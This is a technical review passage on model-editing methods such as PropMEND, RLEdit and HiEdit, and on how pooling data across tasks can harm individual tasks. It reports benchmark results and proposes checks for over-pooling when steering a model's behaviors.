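A model that learns that Keir Starmer is prime minister should also be able to give the prime minister's year of birth. MEND's loss rewards only the answer to a rephrased question. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) instead trains the editor on questions that combine the new fact with something the model already knows. It also computes the gradient from the fact written as plain text, rather than as a question and answer, and can edit lower layers than MEND did.

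Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on Llama 3.2 1B with an existing dataset, RippleEdit. On questions whose answers don't appear in the new fact, the model scored 9.2% without editing, 8.2% with MEND, 12.7% with MEMIT and 22.4% with PropMEND. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. The scores are low partly because the model often didn't know the other fact the question required.

Liu and colleagues therefore built another dataset around well-known entities and relations. Each edit describes a fictional person or company. For example, one describes Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States and later lived in South Korea and China, and the edited model is asked for the currency of the country where he was born. They trained the editor on 4,000 such edits to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, then tested it with entities (such as countries) and relations (such as currency) that either appeared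 in the training edits or were new. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Both in training | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Best other editing method | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more edits | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

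PropMEND raised the score by 56 points when the entities and relations were familiar, but by less than 9 when both were new. The model could answer over half of those questions when the fact was in the prompt, so a lack of background knowledge doesn't explain most of the difference.

Liu and colleagues also trained a larger version of PropMEND on more edits (30,000), using an editor with 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it edits. This version was almost perfect on familiar entities and relations, but its score when both were new stayed the same.

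In a version of PropMEND that edits fewer layers, training on rephrased questions instead of inference questions lowered the score on familiar entities and relations from 56.7% to 10.6%. An editor trained to handle rephrasing evidently doesn't learn to make a fact usable in other inferences. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, so it isn't clear whether PropMEND would work for a long series of edits.

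### Why edits in sequence fail

Corrections usually arrive over months, so each new edit has to work on a model that earlier edits have changed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Mirage of Model Editing* with 1,000 edits, one after another.

They also tested success more realistically. In the usual test, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each next one, and anything it writes beyond the answer's length doesn't count. In the realistic test, the model writes the whole answer itself and another model judges it. These are their results for Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary trivia and search questions it had answered wrongly before editing.

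| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 61% | 53% | 7% |
| MEND | 94% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 96% | 59% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 93% | 55% | 0.2% | 0% |

Even for a single edit, pooling gave MEND no advantage over fine-tuning on the correction alone. In Mistral 7B, the two scored about the same on these questions, at 54% and 56%.

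After 1,000 edits, MEND's success rate was zero in both models and on all three datasets. In a further test, it fell to zero within 100 edits. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the editor's training, which used only the original model. Its updates therefore suit that model and not one that other edits have changed. The problem probably worsens with each edit, because every bad update makes the model less like the original.

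But this can't explain all of the failures, because ROME and MEMIT have no trained editor and did almost as badly. Fine-tuning kept about half of the edits but ruined nearly all of the model's answers to unrelated questions.

### Training on whole sequences of edits

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, responded by training the editor on sequences. Their method, RLEdit, works through a sequence as follows:

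1. It computes the gradient for the next correction on the current model, including all the edits so far.
2. The editor turns this gradient into an update, and RLEdit applies it.
3. RLEdit computes a loss that covers the new correction, several recent ones and unrelated questions. Older corrections count less, and a further term penalizes large updates.

At the end of the sequence, RLEdit adds up the losses and adjusts the editor to reduce the total. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the negative loss as the reward. Training now includes edited models, and an update that damages earlier edits increases the loss.

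The RLEdit test used 8,000 corrections in 400 batches of 20. The next table gives scores out of 100 for producing the new answers on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. AlphaEdit has no trained editor and instead calculates each update with a formula that protects existing facts. The retrained versions of MEND and MALMEN train their editors again for each new edit.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
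|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 | 81.2 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND, retrained | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 | 46.6 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 84.4 | 71.1 |

Retraining hardly helped MEND, which suggests that an outdated editor was not the only problem. A likely reason is that MEND's loss covers only one edit at a time, so even retraining does not teach the editor to preserve earlier edits. Li and colleagues also applied RLEdit's training method to MEND and MALMEN. In runs of 2,000 edits, this improved MEND's scores by an average of 22.89% and MALMEN's by 51.86%.

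The failure isn't universal. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, ordinary MALMEN scored 94.6 with Gemma 2, close to RLEdit's 95.4. All of these scores are based on earlier evaluation standards, so they may overstate how well the edited models would do in Yang and colleagues' realistic test.

RLEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit in Llama 3 was small when edits came in batches. It was much larger when *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied 8,000 ZsRE corrections one at a time, which requires 8,000 successive updates instead of 400. RLEdit still scored 81.4, while AlphaEdit scored 16.2. A trained editor therefore seems most useful for a long series of separate updates.

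Wang and colleagues' own method, HiEdit, adds a second network that chooses which layers to change for each correction. This network is rewarded according to how much better its edit does than one that changes all the available layers. HiEdit improved on RLEdit by 8.48% on average. In Gemma 2, it raised the ZsRE score from 69.1 to 82.1, but in Llama 3 only from 81.4 to 82.1. Choosing the layers at random for a trained RLEdit editor gave 81.0 in Llama 3, so the learned choice had little effect on whether the edits succeeded. It did more to preserve unrelated answers, which scored 48.4 with HiEdit and 30.3 with random layers.

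These results also depend on the scoring method. On CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to edit into a model, RLEdit scored 66.4 in Llama 3 by the usual measure. When Wang and colleagues required the new answer's tokens to be the model's top predictions, RLEdit scored 27.9 and HiEdit scored 31.7.

*MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) also uses the term meta-learning, but its method doesn't train an editor on other edits. Methods like AlphaEdit first set the output a layer should produce for the new fact. They then look for a weight change that produces it without disturbing other facts, but this constraint often blocks part of the intended change. MetaKE estimates how much will be blocked and revises the intended output before making the edit.

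In Llama 3, after 2,000 ZsRE corrections in batches of 100, MetaKE scored 96.8, AlphaEdit 94.3, MALMEN 39.7 and MEND 0.9. The comparison leaves out RLEdit, so it doesn't show which of the two newer methods is better, but it shows that 2,000 edits can succeed without a trained editor. The company could correct 200 facts in two batches of this size and might not need pooling.

### From facts to behavior

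A pooled rule seems to work only in conditions like those it was trained on. PropMEND did worse on new relations, and MEND failed when the model had already been edited. James–Stein shrinks very little when the tasks are far apart, but MEND has no comparable safeguard, because its editor produces an update even when the model is unlike the one it was trained on. A developer could add a safeguard by testing each update on a few other questions and using an unpooled method if the update fails.

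The editor also needs plenty of training edits. In *EMSEdit*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that MALMEN's performance on 1,000 simultaneous edits dropped sharply when it had only a single batch of training edits, the same size as the test batch. That also meant only one training step, so lack of data may not be the only cause. RLEdit did better on longer sequences of edits, apparently because its training set in these experiments grew with the sequence. Making two successive updates per edit instead of one helped when data were scarce, but too many updates caused overfitting.

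There is little evidence on whether such editors would work for behavior. The main tests of RLEdit and HiEdit cover only facts, and both papers list this as a limitation. Yang and colleagues cite work that uses editing to protect privacy or reduce bias, but they report no results from it. The closest evidence comes from SHINE. Its adapters stored facts but made models worse at household tasks until Zhao and colleagues trained SHINE further. An editor trained on facts may likewise need training on behaviors before it can change them.

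MEND's loss would also need to change for some behaviors. A fact has a fairly clear boundary, so it is easy to find unrelated questions whose answers should stay the same. The same is true of the caution about dosage, which shouldn't affect answers to questions unrelated to medicine. But "avoid slang" applies to almost every prompt, so a penalty for changing the model's answers would work against the edit. The company would need to penalize changes in content but not in style.

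It could then train an editor on its own 200 behaviors. For each behavior, it would compute a gradient from five of the ten pairs, have the editor turn that gradient into an update, and evaluate the update on the other five. PropMEND's results suggest that the evaluation pairs should include the kinds of text where the behavior matters, such as emails and summaries, not just reworded versions of the first five.

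But 200 behaviors are far fewer than PropMEND's 4,000 training edits, and an editor that learns mostly from changes of style could do harm when the company uses it for the dosage rule. To test for this, the company should leave whole groups of related behaviors out of training, as Liu, Durrett and Choi did with relations. If it left out only "avoid slang" and trained on the other kinds of formality, a good result would be weak evidence that the editor can handle an unfamiliar kind of behavior.

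## Tests of over-pooling: when other tasks do harm

Most of the experiments so far report averages, but the company needs all 200 of its behavior changes to work. *Negative transfer* means that a task does worse because training also used other tasks. One cause is *over-pooling*, giving the other tasks so much weight that the result misses what is distinct about this one. Several groups have tested for such harm, or for gains that only seem to come from pooling.

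### Counting rescues and harms

*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that does household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Given the scene, a trained model proposes the arm's next five actions, and a small network called an editor changes them. Researchers usually train one editor per task. Huang and colleagues instead trained a single editor on 2, 16 or 112 tasks and tested it on 18 others without further training.

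Each test ran twice from the same starting position, once with the editor and once without. A rescue is a test in which only the edited robot succeeds, and a harm is one in which only the unedited robot succeeds. The change in success rate is therefore the share of rescues minus the share of harms.

The editor came in three versions. The first outputs new actions and is penalized in training for departing from the proposed ones. The second has the same penalty but adds a correction to the proposed actions. The third adds a correction within fixed limits, without a penalty. All figures in the table are percentages. Without an editor, the robot succeeded in about 23% of runs on the 18 held-out tasks.

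| Editor | Training tasks | Success, training tasks | Success, held-out tasks | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actions, penalty | 2 | 87.0 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 21.6 |
| | 16 | 93.0 | 40.3 | 24.9 | 8.4 |
| | 112 | 94.7 | 57.6 | 40.4 | 6.2 |
| Correction, penalty | 2 | 92.0 | 19.7 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| | 16 | 91.6 | 45.1 | 27.9 | 6.7 |
| | 112 | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 4.9 |
| Correction, fixed limits | 2 | 93.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 22.8 |
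| | 16 | 85.6 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| | 112 | 93.6 | 50.0 | 36.8 | 10.2 |

With two training tasks, every version made the robot worse at the held-out tasks. The version that writes new actions lowered success from 23.00% to 5.44%. The same editor succeeded in 87% of runs on its own two tasks, so the harm wasn't visible in the training results. With 16 and then 112 training tasks, rescues rose and harms fell in all three versions. Longer training doesn't explain the improvement, because the 112-task editors outperformed the 16-task ones after about half as many training steps.

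Some harm appears by chance. When Huang and colleagues ran the unedited robot twice, in about 2% of cases the second run failed where the first had succeeded. All the editors in the table did more harm than that.

Huang and colleagues tested the 16-task editors on 96 further tasks. The version that writes new actions raised average success from 19% to 41%, but success fell on 23 of the tasks. The 112-task editors mostly harmed tasks that the robot could already do at least half the time. (A task that always fails can't get worse.) For example, the unedited robot succeeded in 55% of its attempts to put wine on a cabinet, and two of the three 112-task editors lowered this to between 22% and 24%. An editor trained on that task alone reached about 91%.

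The gains also depend on the baseline. The robot normally carries out eight actions before it looks at the scene again, but in these tests it looked again after five. With eight actions and no editor, it succeeded in 41% of runs on the held-out tasks. The 112-task editors beat that by 7 to 17 points, but none of the 16-task editors in the table beat it by more than about four.

When Huang and colleagues halved every correction made by the 112-task editor with fixed limits, harms fell from 11.5% to 5.6% and success rose from 49% to 58%. The other two versions also improved. Halving shrinks the corrections toward zero, which would leave the robot alone, and it's a simple safeguard for any shared intervention. Reducing the corrections only in certain situations, such as unfamiliar scenes, worked no better than reducing all of them by the same average amount.

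Halving an editor's changes does little to help when the pool of training tasks is much too narrow, though. In another simulator, an editor trained on four tasks raised success on those tasks from 75% to 84% but lowered it on 12 others from 71% to 25%. Halving its changes reduced harms only from 48% to 41%.

### When every task needs the same change

Pooling is much safer when the tasks all need the same change. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) steered robot models to move more slowly. They collected activations from fast and slow movements and learned a map from the fast ones to the slow ones. When the robot's current activation resembled those from fast movements, they shifted that activation halfway toward its slow counterpart.

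They learned this map either from one task or from all ten tasks in a set, and tested it on new starting positions. With ten tasks, both models slowed down significantly on all three sets. With one task, the results were less consistent, and the smaller model's change on the most varied set wasn't significant (*p* = 0.09). The difference may be partly because a single task supplied fewer activations.

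The larger model also slowed down significantly on tasks that were not used to learn the map. The effect was weaker when the map was learned from a different set of tasks, and attempts to speed the robot up hardly transferred to two of the three sets.

The company's closest equivalent would be to combine examples of "avoid slang" from emails, summaries and chats. The right change is probably similar in all three, so even complete pooling might work. Combining "avoid slang" with the caution about dosage is more like applying an editor trained on two robot tasks to a third.

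### Which tasks help which

A larger pool can also contain tasks that interfere with the target. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) used GPT-5-mini to generate eight types of exercise from 110 neuroscience papers. The types included definitions, causal explanations, critiques of methods and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. They trained LoRAs on 6,000-example mixtures of these types and tested each LoRA on a type missing from its mixture.

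From many such runs, they fitted a regression:

accuracy on the target = constant + sum of the effects of the types in the mixture

They call the table of these effects for every target a *transfer map*. An effect can be negative, and type A's effect on type B can differ from B's effect on A. In Qwen3 32B, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The effects in the two directions differed measurably in 14 of the 28 pairs of types and clearly had opposite signs in three pairs.

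Critiques did the most harm, lowering accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.7 points when they replaced an average type. Training on all seven other types raised accuracy on those questions only from 20% to 22%. Siboni and Rostami then used the map to choose four of the seven types, leaving out critiques, and training on those four raised accuracy to 34%. When critiques were the target, accuracy was 7% without training, 8% after training on all seven other types and 16% after training on the chosen ones.

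This affects how to read Huang and colleagues' results. Suppose six types each raise accuracy by 3 points and a seventh lowers it by 10. The average effect is still a gain of about 1.1 points, so larger mixtures will tend to do better, but dropping the harmful type would gain 10 points. Siboni and Rostami prove that evidence of this kind, in which accuracy rises with the number of tasks, shows only that the average added task helps, not that every task should be added.

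Choosing partners by similarity would not have solved the problem. A similarity score is the same in both directions and can't be negative in the way an effect can. In two models, mixtures of the types most similar to the target scored 3 to 10 points below the map's mixtures of the same size on multi-hop questions and critiques. Cosines between steering vectors may be no better a guide. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors from different datasets in a model where steering had no effect on behavior.

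Siboni and Rostami fitted a map from only 24 runs, rather than hundreds, at each of four smaller model sizes. In all 12 comparisons, the mixtures chosen from these maps beat training on every type, by 6.5 points on average. At the 32-billion-parameter size, 24 runs took about 22 GPU-hours.

On a smaller collection of cancer abstracts, choosing mixtures with the map gave no benefit. Mixtures chosen for one target type also lowered accuracy on the other types by about 2.4 points on average, so each target needs its own mixture. Because the total was always 6,000 examples, dropping one type left room for more examples of the rest, which may account for some of the gain.

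The company couldn't fit a full map for 200 behaviors. For each target, the regression would have 199 effects and a constant, so it would need at least 200 training runs. With about eight groups of behaviors instead, 24 runs might be enough. The company would have to train some interventions to find out which groups belong together, as with Khan's condition for splitting tasks into clusters. It would also need more than ten test questions per target, because the standard error of a 50% success rate on ten questions is 16 percentage points, which is larger than the gain from dropping critiques.

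### A shared prompt that learned nothing about users

A pooled method can also seem to work without learning anything about the tasks. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by treating each user as a task. The method starts with a written instruction for turning a user's history into a short profile. The model then uses the profile to predict how that user would categorize a news article or rate a product.

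The instruction is the shared part. The method repeatedly asks the model to rewrite the instruction in light of wrong predictions for 40 training users, and keeps the version that does best for 30 others. Byrne and colleagues then tested that version on 200 new users.

They included two controls. One used the starting instruction unchanged. The other rewrote the instruction in the same way but with scrambled training data, in which each user's profile came from another user's history. Scrambling keeps the amount and style of the data the same but removes the connection between a user's history and their later choices. If the method learns to use this connection, scrambling should make the resulting instruction worse.

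| Method | News, accuracy | Ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Profile of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Starting instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Instruction trained on scrambled users | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| Instruction trained on correct users | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| 20 of the user's own past items in the prompt | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The trained instruction did no better than the one it started from, and the differences between the three instructions weren't significant. The method beat using no personal information by 12 points on news, so it would have looked successful without these controls. For ratings, it did much worse than putting the user's own past items in the prompt, which requires no pooling.

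Byrne and colleagues attribute this to the score used to choose the instruction. On the 30 users, the score was 0.833 with the correct histories and 0.800 with scrambled ones, which is not a significant difference. They conclude that the score can't be used to distinguish a user's own history from a stranger's. That conclusion may be too strong, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.12. The right history clearly mattered for the test users, whose results were much worse with a random user's profile. Thirty users may have been too few to guide the rewriting.

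Byrne and colleagues changed only the prompt, and they used one model and two benchmarks. A similar test on weights came out differently. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) used a hypernetwork to generate a LoRA from each user's past writing. For a small Gemma model, the score for word overlap with the user's real text was 33.1 with one LoRA for everyone and 34.1 with the generated ones. The score fell to 31.9 when the hypernetwork received another user's writing, so the hypernetwork was using information about the individual user. Even with the correct writing, however, 23% of users did no better than with the single LoRA.

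### Scrambling pooled steering vectors

The company could scramble its contrastive pairs in two ways, which answer different questions.

To check whether a behavior's own examples still matter, a researcher could replace the ten pairs for "avoid slang" with the ten for "use fewer exclamation marks", keep the pooling the same, and test the new vector on slang. If it works as well as the original, the pooling has left the slang pairs with little or no influence on the vector.

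The difference can be small. In the earlier example of closely related behaviors, the pooled vector was 27 degrees from the true one and the group mean was 30 degrees from it. Swapping in another group member's pairs would put the pooled vector about 33 degrees away. A test on a few prompts probably couldn't distinguish these three vectors, so the company would need to average over many swaps and prompts.

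To test whether the other behaviors contribute anything, the company could scramble their pairs instead. For each of the other 199 behaviors, it would reverse five of the ten pairs, subtracting the activation with the behavior from the one without it. The true vector then cancels out, leaving only noise. It would recompute the group mean or shared subspace from the scrambled pairs and fit "avoid slang" again. If pooling still helps as much, the gain didn't come from what the other behaviors have in common.

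*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used a similar control on steering vectors for single behaviors. The real vectors shifted the model's answers in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while vectors from examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

Reversing pairs can't detect every false gain. Suppose in all 200 sets of multiple-choice pairs, the answer that shows the behavior is usually (A). Each vector will then partly encode "answer (A)", and pooling will strengthen that part because all the behaviors share it. The pooled vectors will do well on tests with the same flaw, and reversing the pairs will remove the gain, just as it would remove a real one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in vectors meant to improve logical reasoning, which can push the model toward one label. The company can avoid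 this by balancing the answer letters and testing its vectors on open-ended writing.

### Five checks

A developer can look for over-pooling with these checks:

1. Report results for every task, including the worst one, and count rescues and harms against the same intervention without pooling.
2. Repeat that comparison at several sample sizes, because pooling can help with ten examples and hurt with 500.
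3. Leave out whole types of task when training the shared part, then test on them.
4. Scramble the examples and see whether the gain disappears.
5. Let the data set the pooling weight, separately for each task if possible, and include no pooling among the options.

The unpooled intervention needs as much tuning as the pooled one, or the comparison will favor pooling. Tian and colleagues found with aerial images that the unpooled intervention can be hard to beat even with many tasks in the pool.

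Leaving whole task types out of training can also change which method looks best. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) trained a hypernetwork on 13 of 14 puzzle types and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. Giving the network the puzzle type improved results on familiar types but worsened them on new types. Abdali and Cameron saw a similar contrast between tasks of one type and tasks of mixed types when they reused part of another task's adapter.

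### Checking the caution about dosage

Caution about dosage is the sort of behavior these checks should protect. Suppose the other 199 behaviors are all kinds of formality. As in the example above, their group mean has a squared length of 300, and each behavior's distinct part has a squared length of 100. The dosage vector has a squared length of 400 and is at right angles to everything they share. Each behavior's vector is estimated from ten pairs, with a squared error of 410. The table shows how far the estimated vectors are from the true ones if the company doesn't pool, gives every behavior's own pairs a weight of 0.2, or sets the weight separately for each behavior.

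| | No pooling | Same weight for all | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical formality behavior | 45° | 27° | 27° |
| Caution about dosage | 45° | 75° | 49° |
| Average over all 200 | 45° | 27° | 27° |

When all tasks get the same weight, the average angle looks excellent, but the dosage vector is only 22 degrees from the shared formality direction, so it would mostly make the model more formal. The outlying tasks in the shrinkage calculations have the same problem, and it shows up only in the results for individual tasks.

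Here the company could detect the problem before doing any steering. The squared distance from a behavior's own estimate to the group mean is about 510 for a typical formality behavior and about 1,110 for dosage. Chance would rarely move these figures by more than about 40, or by more than a few hundred if the noise lies in only about 50 directions. Subtracting the noise of 410 from 1,110 leaves 700, so the formula for *w* gives the dosage pairs a weight of 700/1,110, or 0.63. The resulting vector is 49 degrees from the true one, slightly worse than the estimate without pooling.

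Distances are less useful for trained adapters, whose parameters can differ for reasons unrelated to the task, so the company would have to compare their behavior instead. It should compare behavior for vectors too, since the later layers may respond to only part of the difference between two vectors. A test prompt takes less work to write than a contrastive pair because it needs only a question and a way to judge the answer.

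Suppose the company writes 50 medical questions. The unpooled intervention produces the caution on 30 of them and the pooled one on 15, because pooling adds the caution on 5 questions (rescues) and removes it on 20 (harms). If rescues and harms were equally likely, 20 or more of the 25 changes would be harms only about 0.2% of the time. With ten questions and the same proportions, there would be one rescue and four harms, and a result at least that bad would occur 19% of the time. The company should also test non-medical questions, because an intervention that adds the caution to every answer would pass the medical test.

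If the company runs this test on all 200 behaviors, some will look worse by luck. Even at the 0.2% level, there is about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. The company should retest the worst few on new questions before removing them from the pool.

The other checks would lead to the same conclusion about dosage. If the company replaced the dosage pairs with pairs about slang, using the same weight for all, the vector would be 90 degrees from the true one instead of 75. Neither vector would produce much caution, so the swap would make little difference to the test results. If the company learned a shared subspace from the formality behaviors alone, that subspace would contain almost none of the dosage vector. If it wrote 100 pairs for dosage, a vector fitted without the other 199 behaviors would be about 18 degrees from the true one.
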